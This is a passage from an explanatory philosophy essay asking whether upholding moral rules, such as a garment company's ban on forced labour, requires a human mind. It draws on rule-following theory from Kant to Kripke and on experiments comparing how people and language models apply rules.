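# Does Moral Compliance Require a Human Mind?

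## The claim that upholding moral rules needs no human mind

Moral compliance means upholding moral rules that someone else has already established. It differs from moral decision-making, which means working out what is right where no accepted rule settles the matter, or choosing which rule to adopt. Many people think moral decision-making requires a human mind. Some writers agree but say that compliance does not, so a machine, or a person acting largely out of habit, could uphold a moral rule. Whether they are right depends partly on philosophy (what it is to follow a rule or apply it to a case) and partly on psychology (how people comply, and what kinds of minds they attribute to others).

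The clearest statement of the claim comes from Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, a paper by researchers in marketing, management and psychology. Their example is a garment manufacturer that wants no forced or child labour in its supply chain. The company first commits itself to outside standards: the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, and guidance for clothing and footwear firms from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. It then needs someone, or something, to see that the standards hold in practice. Nyilasy and colleagues list five tasks for that role:

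1. knowing the labour, human rights and environmental standards;
2. knowing the supply chain, including where subcontracting and other risky practices occur;
3. checking suppliers' disclosures, audit reports and outside signals, which takes skill with data;
4. staying clear of conflicts of interest;
5. documenting decisions and passing cases up for audit.

The company settled whether forced labour is wrong when it signed up to the standards, so no task on the list involves deciding that. A compliance officer or a software system could do the job, and Nyilasy and colleagues think the software has an advantage because it has no bonus to protect. They call hidden self-interested reasons, such as protecting a bonus, ulterior motives.

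### The argument in premises

Nyilasy and colleagues do not number their steps, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Moral decisions, on a common view, need a human mind, one capable of ethical awareness, reasoning and compassion.
2. Moral compliance takes over decisions that somebody else has already made.
3. What compliance calls for is consistent application of rules, visible neutrality and a record that others can check.
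4. People themselves can comply semi-automatically, that is, largely without deliberation.
5. So moral compliance does not require a human mind.

Premise 1 does less work than its position suggests. Nyilasy and colleagues report it as a widespread opinion, linked to the theory that morality rests on perceived minds, and they do not defend it themselves. Suppose it is true, and suppose the reasons behind it have no bearing on compliance. Then one argument for requiring a mind in compliance has gone, and others may remain. Composing a sonata takes musical understanding. Playing it from the score takes over the composer's decisions, and most listeners would say that playing it well takes musical understanding too, of a different kind. (A player piano also gets through the notes. People disagree about what is missing.)

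In support of premise 2, Nyilasy and colleagues point out that societies have shaped their moral rules over centuries, so people in morally charged situations can often just consult the rules and follow them. That seems right for much of ordinary life, but it doesn't fit one of their examples well, the ethics committees that review clinical trials and keep researchers within accepted bounds. Such a committee has to weigh the risks of a particular trial against its likely benefits, often with only general principles to go on, so its job includes making moral decisions as well as following rules.

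The argument depends most on premise 4. Nyilasy and colleagues support it with the rule-following experiments of Gächter and colleagues, but the people in any such experiment have human minds. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking about it still has one. She once learned what the light means, she would notice if it stuck on red for ten minutes, and she could explain to a passenger why she had stopped. The step from "people comply without much deliberation" to "compliance needs no human mind" requires a further premise, that deliberation at the moment of acting is all a human mind contributes to compliance. Nyilasy and colleagues do not argue for this premise, and it is far from obvious.

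A defender could drop premise 4 and argue from the task list instead. If the role consists of the five tasks, and something without a human mind can do all five, then the role needs no human mind, however people perform them. This looks like the better argument. The dispute then becomes whether something without a human mind can do the tasks, two of which Nyilasy and colleagues describe as forms of knowledge, and whether the list is complete.

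### Four conclusions in one

The conclusion is less definite than it looks. Nyilasy and colleagues word it differently in different places, and the wordings amount to at least four claims:

- **Compliance needs no mind of any kind.** This is the literal sense of their remark that it "may occur semi-automatically, without assuming a mind".
- **Compliance needs no humanlike mind.** An agent can fit the task, they write, "without needing to have a humanlike mind". That leaves room for a mind of some other sort.
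- **Compliance involves no moral judgement.** In their abstract, AI upholds existing norms "without exercising subjective discretion".
- **Observers need not attribute a humanlike mind to the complying agent.** Such an agent "may be perceived as an appropriate moral agent" without one.

The claims about humanlike minds and about observers are both based on the same sentence in the paper, which suggests that the paper links them closely.

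Psychologists commonly divide the minds people perceive into two parts: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Something with agency but no experience would have a mind, though hardly a humanlike one. If compliance needed only agency, it would require a mind, but not necessarily a humanlike one. Nyilasy and colleagues seem to draw on a similar distinction when they say people may see the lack of experience, in particular, as a shortcoming of AI.

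Exercising moral judgement is also different from having a mind. A clerk who stamps forms according to a checklist has a human mind but may exercise no moral judgement while doing so. So one could hold that compliance involves no moral judgement but still requires a mind, perhaps because only a creature with a mind can understand the checklist.

The claim about observers concerns mind attribution, the ascribing of mental capacities to something whether or not it has them. Observers could accept an agent that is very bad at upholding moral rules, or reject one that does it flawlessly. The paper's five studies all measured observers' reactions, so they bear on this claim but not on the other three. Nyilasy and colleagues say that they make no claim about whether humans would really behave less morally than AI. Even the claim about observers needs qualifying, because by their account people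 infer that the AI has no ulterior motives, which is itself a view about its mind.

Of the four claims, the one about humanlike minds fits the premises best. Premise 1 reserves humanlike awareness, reasoning and compassion for moral decisions, and the premises about neutrality and record-keeping give no reason to require them for upholding moral rules. Those premises also give no reason to rule out minds altogether.

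### Keeping a rule and enforcing it

"Upholding" a rule can mean keeping it, by making one's own conduct fit it, or enforcing it, by checking other people's conduct against it or making that conduct fit. The post at the garment company consists mostly of enforcement, because any forced labour is likely to happen at a supplier. Nyilasy and colleagues note that banks already use systems against fraud and money laundering, and these also mostly enforce rules. They also give the example of chatbots that refuse requests that would break their built-in rules, which is closer to keeping a rule. The experiments behind the word "semi-automatically" also concern keeping, since the participants were given a rule and either obeyed it or did not.

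A speed camera can enforce the speed limit without driving, but its success does not show that drivers can keep to the limit without paying attention. The reverse inference is no safer, since a driver who keeps to the limit by habit might make a poor traffic officer.

Evidence about keeping moral rules may not apply to enforcing them, for several reasons. People usually know what they themselves are doing, so they can keep a rule by habit. An enforcer can't find out by habit what a distant subcontractor is doing, and has to work from documents, some written by people with a reason to deceive. The temptations also differ, since a supplier gains by breaking the rule, while an inspector gains by looking away, or sometimes by being too zealous. Enforcement also affects other people. If the garment company drops a supplier, the supplier's owner and workers suffer, and they may reasonably want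 someone to explain the decision and hear their side. A person who only keeps a rule seldom owes anyone an explanation or a hearing.

Keeping rules and enforcing them overlap, because enforcers must also keep rules, such as treating like cases alike and logging every decision. Evidence that people keep rules without much thought may therefore help explain how an inspector gets through the routine parts of the day, but it is much less useful for explaining how the inspector finds forced labour.

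### Compliance as a problem of motive

Nyilasy and colleagues take the contrast between deciding and complying from business ethics, where it served a different purpose. Buchanan (1996), in *Perfecting Imperfect Duties*, distinguished compliance problems from genuine moral dilemmas, and *The Infelicities of Business Ethics in the Third World* (1999) quotes the definitions. In a dilemma, valid duties or values conflict, and one must work out what one ought to do. In a compliance problem, one knows one's obligations but struggles to fulfil them because of self-interest or loyalty to a group or organisation.

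Only a being with interests or loyalties can have a compliance problem in this sense. A purchasing manager at the garment company has one if she knows that a supplier uses forced labour and her bonus depends on cheap cloth. A screening program with no stake in the price of cloth does not, and Nyilasy and colleagues claim this as an advantage of AI. They take it as self-evident that an AI has no desire for wealth, status or power. Even if they are right, this removes only one obstacle to compliance. It doesn't show that the program has what compliance requires, since a rock also has no conflicts of interest.

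Buchanan also thought that the division into dilemmas and compliance problems was incomplete. Some duties are imperfect, meaning that they set a vague goal, such as treating workers decently, without specifying exactly what anyone must do. Businesses can act together to turn such goals into definite obligations, which he called perfecting them. Signing up to a shared labour standard looks like an example. So somebody did moral work before the compliance role existed, and whoever holds that role has to do some of the remaining work wherever the standard is still vague, for instance about what counts as "safe" working conditions. *The Infelicities of Business Ethics in the Third World* uses examples from Melanesia to describe another kind of problem, in which an agent entirely fails to recognise the norms behind the available options. Such an agent is neither torn between duties nor tempted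 to neglect a known one.

Geva (2000), in *Moral Decision Making in Business*, objected that models of ethical decision-making had concentrated on conflicts of principle and neglected the other problems managers face, including compliance problems. In her three-phase alternative, a manager first evaluates a course of action by principles, then considers the situation from the standpoint of virtue, and finally adapts the decision to the norms that people around her actually accept. Geva deals with compliance problems in the second phase. That makes sense if the problem is one of motive, because someone who already knows the right thing to do gains little from another principle and needs the character to act on the ones she has. In a 2006 typology, Geva sorted moral problems along two dimensions, moral judgement and moral motivation. If the term keeps Buchanan's meaning there, compliance problems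 belong where the judgement is clear and the motivation is weak.

Nyilasy and colleagues borrow the term from a literature in which compliance is a test of character, which is an odd origin for the idea that compliance needs no human mind.

### Can anything without a mind adhere to a virtue?

Virtue also appears in Nyilasy and colleagues' definition of moral compliance as "adherence to the moral rules and virtues". They credit the phrase to Shirai and Watanabe, who study how people judge moral and immoral acts. Shirai and Watanabe wrote "rules or virtues", so living up to a virtue would count as compliance even where no rule applies. The acts they studied included helping others, cooperating and showing loyalty to one's group, none of which amounts to checking cases against a written standard.

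Aristotle gives the classic account of acting from virtue in Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He compares virtue with grammar, noting that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, or at someone else's prompting, without being a grammarian. Similarly, an act is just if it is the sort of thing a just person would do, but performing it is not enough to make the agent just or to count as acting justly. To act justly, the agent must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character.

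"Adherence to virtues" can be read in two ways. It might mean only that an agent's conduct matches what a virtuous person would do. Philosophers call this conforming, as opposed to following, which means doing the thing because it is required. Software could conform to justice in this sense, and so could a coin toss that happened to come out right. Or adherence might mean acting as the virtuous person acts, which takes knowledge, choice and character, and therefore a fairly complex mind. Aristotle's remark about prompting raises a problem for the idea of moral compliance in particular, because taking over someone else's decision looks much like acting on a prompt. The problem does not necessarily defeat the idea, since a person can take a rule from somebody else, come to see the point of it, and then choose to keep it for its own sake.

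The best reply for a defender comes from the same chapter. Aristotle says that crafts differ from virtues because the products of a craft have their merit in themselves. A good shoe is good whatever the shoemaker was thinking. Perhaps compliance work is a craft. The important result at the garment company is that no one in the supply chain works under coercion, and a worker freed from it has little reason to care whether the inspector acted for justice or for a salary. This reply seems largely right for enforcement. Many good human inspectors would also fail Aristotle's conditions, so it would be strange to demand them of everyone who does the job. But anyone who makes this reply should take "virtues" out of the definition or admit that the word refers only to outward conduct.

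### Compliance as a complete set of rules

Julmi (2023), in *Analysis and Intuition Effectiveness in Moral Problems*, comes closer to what Nyilasy and colleagues need. He starts from Geva's typology, sets aside the dimension of motivation, and divides her dimension of judgement into moral uncertainty (a lack of guidance or information) and moral equivocality (conflicting moral interpretations). Problems that are low on both are compliance problems, which do not require anyone to be tempted. In these problems, explicit rules cover every potential case, and there is "neither room for interpretation nor a need for additional information".

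This definition is much easier for machines to meet, but Julmi still regards applying a rule to decide what ought to be done as a moral judgement. He argues that people make this judgement best by conscious, step-by-step analysis, because intuition is prone to error here. In hiring, for example, compliance rules may serve to correct gut feelings about women or minority candidates. Such analysis is quite different from following rules "semi-automatically", but the two accounts do not directly contradict each other, because Julmi describes how people should judge compliance problems, whereas the rule-following experiments concern what people actually do. His account even gives some support to the claim that upholding moral rules needs no human mind. The analysis he recommends means working through explicit information in sequence, which anyone with enough of that information can easily do,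 and it seems among the mental activities likeliest to be possible without feeling.

But it is doubtful how much of the garment company's work counts as compliance by Julmi's definition. He calls slave-like labour a categorical problem, meaning that the community accepts no exception, whatever good the labour might do. The rule is therefore settled, but the facts of a case may not be. Julmi also describes an employee whom others suspect of theft, without evidence. Everyone agrees that theft calls for a sanction, yet he classes this as a problem of professional ethics rather than compliance, because whoever judges the case must gather circumstantial evidence, assess whether the accused is trustworthy, think about the consequences of a verdict and allow for being wrong. The garment company ordinarily faces similar cases, such as a supplier whose subcontractor may be holding workers' passports.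 Two of the five tasks, knowing where the risks lie and checking what suppliers disclose, exist because such facts are hard to establish. Although others have already decided that forced labour is wrong, whoever holds the post still has to judge whether a particular case is forced labour.

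## Recognising that a rule applies to a case

Before anyone can keep or enforce a moral rule, someone or something has to recognise that it applies to the case. Nyilasy and colleagues write that in compliance settings, applying a moral rule "is clearcut and lacks ambiguity". That is true of some rules. An inspector needs little more than a reliable date of birth to apply a ban on employing anyone under fifteen. A ban on forced labour is harder to apply. If recognising forced labour takes moral judgement, then compliance includes some of the moral decision-making that it was supposed to leave to others.

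### What a rule settles in advance

*Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) summarises the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account of how a rule settles a question. Without a rule, people decide by weighing first-order reasons, the ordinary considerations for and against an act. A purchasing manager might weigh the price of cloth against what she has heard about the mill's workers. A rule from a legitimate authority gives her a second-order reason, a reason about how to treat the first-order ones. The authority has already weighed those, presumably better than she would, so she should not weigh them again. Raz called such reasons exclusionary. Once the company has banned forced labour, the low price of the cloth no longer counts as a reason to tolerate it.

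But the ban excludes only reasons for and against tolerating forced labour, such as the low price of the cloth. The manager still has to find out whether a particular mill uses forced labour, for example by asking who keeps the workers' passports.

Hoeft and colleagues tested Raz's account in an online experiment with 784 people in the United States. Each chose between option A, worth six tokens to the chooser, and option B, worth five. One option, picked at random, also gave a passive partner five tokens, and the other gave the partner one. Before deciding, choosers could look up the partner's payoffs, either free or for one cent. Some saw no request, some saw a written request to choose A, and some a request to choose B, with a reminder that they were free to ignore it. Without a request, 32% looked up the payoffs, compared with 25% when there was a request, whichever option it named. Among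 people who did not look, the request for B cut the share choosing A by 51 percentage points. Even among those who had looked and learned that A was better for both parties, it cut that share by 18 points.

People do seem to let a rule replace some of their own weighing, even one as weak as an experimenter's request. But the fall from 32% to 25% is small and only just statistically significant, and Hoeft and colleagues accept that a simple rule of thumb ("do what the instructions ask") would be hard to tell apart from Raz's account. More importantly, people asked to choose B have nothing to recognise, because they can see which option is B, whereas an inspector who likewise looked up less information because she had a rule would do her job badly.

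Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, treated rules as generalisations. A rule forbids a type of act because acts of that type usually cause some harm, so it can forbid harmless acts and allow harmful ones. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) explains his terms with a householder who bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. The ban is overinclusive because it covers a friend's brand-new shoes, which would dirty nothing, and underinclusive because it does not cover a friend with muddy bare feet. A company's ban on every supplier that holds workers' passports would have both problems. It would cover a hostel that keeps passports in a safe at the residents' request, and miss a mill that controls its workers through debt.

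Schauer thought this drawback was often acceptable. Applying the wording takes less time and effort than looking for the best outcome in each case, and people who look for the best outcome make many mistakes. Struchiner and colleagues also quote two other legal theorists, Alexander and Sherwin, who argue that people with perfect motives but limited knowledge would still need definite rules. On this view, law solves "a cognitive, not a motivational, problem". That is almost the reverse of Buchanan's idea that compliance is a problem of motive, and it suits machines better. If rules exist to spare their users difficult thinking, that would explain why something incapable of such thinking can apply some of them. But the rule must be written in terms that its user can check.

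### From facts to a verdict

Applying a rule takes three steps. The first is gathering facts from sources such as payrolls, audit reports and interviews. Someone or something then classifies those facts under the rule's terms, for example by deciding whether an arrangement counts as forced labour. The last step is a verdict on whether the supplier has broken the rule.

If the rule forbids forced labour and this is forced labour, a very simple program can take the last step and conclude that the supplier has broken the rule.

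How much of the sorting a procedure can do depends on the rule's terms. Lawyers distinguish rules in a narrow sense from standards. A rule in the narrow sense specifies what counts as compliance. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. A standard, such as "reasonable care", calls for judgement in the circumstances. A minimum working age is a rule in the narrow sense, and "safe working conditions" is a standard.

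Forced labour falls somewhere between the two. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines it as work that someone is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. Suppose a woman freely signs a contract at a mill, borrows the recruitment fee from the owner, and then learns that she may not leave until she has repaid it. She volunteered to work at the mill, but it is harder to say whether she volunteered to work under that condition. The answer depends partly on what makes consent valid.

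One way around this difficulty is to replace the hard term with signs that are easier to check, such as withheld passports, deductions for debt and wages paid months late. A program can flag any supplier with more than a certain number of these signs, but it is then applying a substitute for the rule. Someone has to choose the signs, and because they are generalisations about forced labour, the program will, as Schauer would expect, wrongly flag some suppliers and miss others.

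Procedures depend on other people most for getting the facts, because a program can use only what someone has recorded. For example, it can compare a mill's payroll with its output records and detect that forty registered workers could not have sewn so many shirts.

### Choosing which mistakes to accept

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule leaves open. Suppose the garment company has 1,000 suppliers, 20 of which use forced labour, and a screening program scores each supplier for risk. With a looser cutoff, the program catches 90% of the suppliers that use forced labour and correctly clears 95% of the rest, while with a stricter cutoff it catches 70% and clears 99%.

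| Invented example | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers using forced labour that the program finds, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Suppliers using forced labour that it misses | 2 | 6 |
| Other suppliers that it wrongly flags, out of 980 | 49 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | nearly 60% |

With the looser cutoff, almost three in four flags are wrong, even though the program clears 95% of innocent suppliers, because there are so many innocent suppliers. The program wrongly flags 5% of the 980 innocent suppliers, which is 49, and correctly flags 18 others, so 27% of its 67 flags are correct.

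The stricter cutoff wrongly flags about 39 fewer suppliers but misses four more that use forced labour. So the looser cutoff is better if missing one supplier that uses forced labour is worse than wrongly flagging about ten that do not. The rule "no forced labour" does not settle whether it is worse. If a flag only leads to a visit, ten needless visits seem worth making to find one mill that uses forced labour. If a flag ends the contract automatically, 49 honest mills lose a customer under the looser cutoff, and some of their workers will lose their jobs. Somebody has to make a moral decision about how much harm to one group is worth risking to protect another.

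The program doesn't have to make this decision. The company's directors could settle on an exchange rate between the two kinds of mistake, publish it, and leave the program to apply it. This is a fair answer on behalf of Nyilasy and colleagues, because it keeps the moral choice with people and leaves the program a mechanical task. But the company's commitment to the outside standards did not include that choice. If the directors never discuss the cutoff, the company will probably use whatever setting the software came with. (A human inspector has a cutoff too, though she may be unable to state it and it may drift between Monday and Friday.)

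Real companies are also in a worse position than this one, because they don't know that the number is 20. They estimate error rates from cases that have already been discovered, so their estimates leave out the best-hidden cases.

### Rules for applying rules

A company might try to remove the remaining judgement by writing more detailed instructions. Immanuel Kant gave a reason to think this can never fully succeed. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that a person using a rule has to tell whether a given case falls under it. If that requires a second rule, the person has to tell whether the case falls under that rule too, and so on without end. At some point the person must see that the case fits without relying on another rule. Kant called this ability judgement and thought practice could sharpen it but no instruction could supply it. He wrote that a doctor, a judge or a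 statesman may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

The regress can start with an inspector's manual that lists withheld passports as a sign of forced labour. One mill keeps passports in a locked cabinet, so the company adds that passports count as withheld only if workers lack access to them. At the next mill, workers can get their passports on request, but they have to ask a supervisor and no one ever has. Another line in the manual could cover this case. Each new line settles some cases, but it also contains a word, such as "access" or "request", that somebody has to apply.

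Kant's regress argument shows that no set of instructions can contain everything needed to apply it, but not that only a mind can supply what is missing. A coin-sorting machine drops each coin into the correct tube because of how it is built, without consulting any further instruction. Human judgement may be something similar, a trained disposition to respond differently to different kinds of case. A Kantian would reply that the machine applies no rule, and that the engineer applied one when she measured the slots. But that reply concerns the further question of whether correct sorting counts as following a rule, and a company that wants to find forced labour first needs the sorting to be correct.

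The regress is a problem for a program that consists entirely of explicit instructions, at least when the rule contains a term like "voluntarily". It is less of a problem for systems that learn from examples. Kant himself thought that examples sharpen judgement. But a system can learn the wrong lesson from its examples, and only testing will show whether it has.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known dispute about applying rules was between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but people may argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought that a rule has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, and that people can apply the rule within the core without moral reasoning.

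Fuller asked what Hart would do about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. Struchiner and colleagues report that Fuller found this case easy, because the memorial threatens nobody's safety and so the rule does not cover it. But Fuller thought that if people need the rule's purpose to see why the truck is allowed, they also need it to see why a car is not. He took a rule's purpose to be the moral goal it should be understood to serve, which may differ from what its makers intended. If he was right, applying any rule involves some moral evaluation. A system incapable of moral evaluation might still turn away the right cars, but it would not know why the rule excludes them.

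The usual answer is that many cases are clear enough in practice. The memorial shows that purpose can matter in an odd case, but it doesn't show that a park keeper must think about purpose before stopping a family car. Likewise, no one needs a theory of consent to classify a mill that locks its workers in at night and beats those who try to leave. This answer seems right about clear cases, and that is enough to support mechanical compliance, provided that something else deals with the unclear ones.

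Fuller's example still causes trouble for that proviso. The truck is a working vehicle in the park, so the wording of the rule clearly covers it, and someone who attended only to the wording would never suspect that the case was unusual. So if a machine is to handle the clear cases and pass on the doubtful ones, it must be able to tell which ones are doubtful. Passing cases up for audit, one of the five tasks that Nyilasy and colleagues list, depends on the same ability. A fixed procedure can pass on cases with features that someone has listed in advance, such as missing documents or a score close to the cutoff, but it will treat an unusual case without those features as routine.

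How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. War memorials are rare in parks, and their supporters can complain to the council. But suppliers learn what inspectors look for. If a company flags mills that hold workers' passports, a mill that uses forced labour can return the passports and control its workers through debt instead, and its record will look clean.

### How people decide whether someone broke a rule

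Hart and Fuller argued from imagined cases and their own intuitions about them. Struchiner and colleagues put similar cases to volunteers, mostly recruited through social media. In their first study, 272 people considered a restaurant that had banned dogs after one ran about and barked at customers. Nearly everyone thought that a misbehaving dog broke the rule, and 90% thought that a quiet dog did, but only 7% thought that a goldfish did. People were almost evenly divided over a guide dog, with 48% saying that it broke the rule.

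The second study varied wording and purpose separately, with 200 people and four rules, including the ban on shoes and the ban on vehicles. The estimated chance that a participant would find a violation was 62% when an act broke the rule's wording but not its purpose, and 22% when it broke the purpose but not the wording. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern (58% and 25%). So both wording and purpose affect how people apply rules, but wording counts for more, at least in fairly clear cases. The pattern failed only for the ban on vehicles in the park, probably because participants didn't count the toy car in the story as a vehicle.

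Borderline cases gave Fuller more support. In a third study, 175 people read about incidents that might have broken a law. In one, a driver caused a crash while dictating a text message, and the law banned sending text messages while driving. One group judged whether he had broken the law, another whether his act matched its wording, and another whether he was morally to blame. Across 24 such cases, judgments about whether the law was broken correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with wording (0.55). Hart could accept this, since he never claimed that wording settles doubtful cases.

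In these studies, "purpose" could mean what the rule-maker wanted or what is morally right, because the rule-makers all had decent aims. Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, separated the two by inventing rule-makers with bad aims. For example, a king forbids driving faster than 30 kilometres per hour, in one version to make the roads safer and in another to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. In the study, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. Violating a good purpose raised the ratings by about two points, while violating a bad one raised them by about a third of a point, which could have been chance. If the students had been trying to carry out the rule-maker's wishes, both purposes should have mattered. Their own moral view of the act seems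 to have affected what they took the rule to cover.

In later experiments in the same series, some participants had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports that wording had a weight of 0.48 in hurried verdicts and 0.66 in delayed ones, on a scale where 1 would mean that wording alone decided every verdict. The weight of purpose fell from 0.39 in hurried verdicts to 0.24 in delayed ones. The people who waited also had to write a short justification, so some of the difference may come from having to defend an answer rather than from having time to think.

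These results fit poorly with the argument from semi-automatic compliance, which treats quick application of a rule as mechanical. Quick verdicts involved more moral appraisal, and people came closer to applying the rule's wording alone when they slowed down. The finding concerns judgements about other people's conduct, so it applies more directly to enforcing rules than to following them. For example, an inspector working quickly through a pile of reports may be relying on her moral reactions without noticing.

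All these experiments also left out the hardest part of the garment company's problem, establishing the facts, because the participants read a paragraph that already stated them.

### Language models and human judges

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, let us study how rules can be applied without a human mind. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 United States federal judges had already taken, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Half the versions portrayed the defendant sympathetically and half did not, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges were influenced by sympathy, and precedent affected them less than it affected GPT-4o. Law students who had taken the experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner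 and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but later work has found similar results. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner was not sure this was a strength. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

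That is a serious worry for a judge but less so for a compliance officer, since a company that bans forced labour does not want its inspector to go easy on a supplier out of sympathy for the owner. Ignoring sympathy is part of the role, and the models seem to do it better here than distinguished professionals.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in a much larger study. They compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties, but remained far more rigid than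 people.

Language models can apply more than the letter of a rule. Nunes and colleagues gave models and 115 people the same short cases about dogs in restaurants, vehicles in parks, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. They wrote new versions of the cases after the first four models had been trained, so those models could not have memorised the answers. One new case involved a well-behaved service dog in the restaurant, and another involved a squawking parrot. Both the wording and the purpose of the rule affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. In a follow-up with four more recent models, Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, lowest 0.78).

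The two sets of results are compatible. A rule against dogs is meant to prevent nuisance, and considering that purpose is different from asking whether the outcome would be just. Nunes and colleagues also stated the purpose in each case and asked only whether the person broke the rule, whereas Katz and Zamir told the models what to base their decisions on. These systems seem able to use wording, purpose or justice, and the instruction seems to strongly influence which one they use. A company would then have to choose between a rule's wording and its purpose when it wrote the instruction, much as it has to choose a cutoff.

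AI models may find standards harder to apply than fixed rules. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers on 25 matters where the legal test is or could be reasonableness, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount and the rest estimated the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favour governments and corporations more than people's answers did. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive, and they had told the models to give only a number, without reasoning. Still, a tendency to favour corporations would be a problem in a system that has to decide whether a supplier's wage deductions are reasonable.

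The results are worse when models have to produce a full legal decision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, and the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. In the written judgments, the examiners found the wrong judicial panels, missing or misplaced reasoning, and a citation of a provision that does not exist. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) likewise argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Newer models may do better than those that sat the Polish exam. But one examiner complained that a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and this matters for compliance too, because a company that uses such a system to save its inspectors' time may have nobody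 left to check its decisions carefully.

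## Following a rule and merely acting in line with it

Even a system that classifies every case correctly might not be following the rule. Imagine a car park exit with a traffic light and a barrier. The barrier has rusted shut, so it stays down whether the light is red or green. A driver pulls up and stops because the light is red. The barrier and the driver both conform to the rule, but only the driver follows it.

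Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, at least one for every condition that is true when the agent acts. A driver who stops at a red light on a rainy Tuesday conforms to a rule about stopping on Tuesdays and another about stopping in the rain, though she has probably never heard of either.

If compliance is only a matter of outward behaviour, anything whose behaviour always fits a moral rule complies with it, including the rusty barrier. But nobody can observe all of a system's behaviour. A company sees a record of past cases and has to rely on the system in new ones. The driver's record is a reason to expect her to stop tomorrow, at another light and in another car, because the rule is part of what makes her stop. The barrier's record gives no such reason, since oiling the barrier could change how it behaves.

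An engineer could connect the barrier to the light, so that the barrier stays down because the light is red. It is less obvious whether the connected barrier follows the rule, and the same doubt arises about software designed to uphold a moral rule.

### One record, many rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a deeper problem in the *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. She then asks him to continue adding two beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he says he went on in the same way as before. Repeating the old examples won't help, because they fit both "add two" and "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, six up to 3000".

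The teacher may reply that she meant him to write 1002. Wittgenstein accepts this in the sense that she would have said "1002" if asked. But she had not thought of that step, let alone the infinitely many others. Explaining the rule in more words only starts a regress like Kant's. Unlike Kant, Wittgenstein concludes from it that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, one that people show in what they do from case to case. A walker follows a signpost because others have trained her to react to it and because there is an established custom of using signposts. Following a rule is a practice, and thinking that one is following a rule is not the same as following it.

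Wittgenstein's account gives some support to the idea that compliance needs no human mind, because it allows a person to follow a rule without consulting it or reflecting on it. He says later in the book that he follows a rule "blindly". But the account also counts against the idea, since a trained reaction is not enough without the custom around it. Wittgenstein imagines two people who yell and stamp their feet in a sequence that some code would translate into a game of chess, and asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing a game. One could ask the same about a screening program. A "1" in its files stands for forced labour only because people use it that way, so the program may depend on a human practice even if no human is involved in its verdicts.

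### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed Wittgenstein's problem into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

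| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If she meant quus, she should answer 5 to go on as before. Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but he asks what fact about her makes it false. All her past answers fit both plus and quus. Citing a general instruction she once gave herself, such as to count out two heaps and then count them together, wouldn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as easily as "plus".

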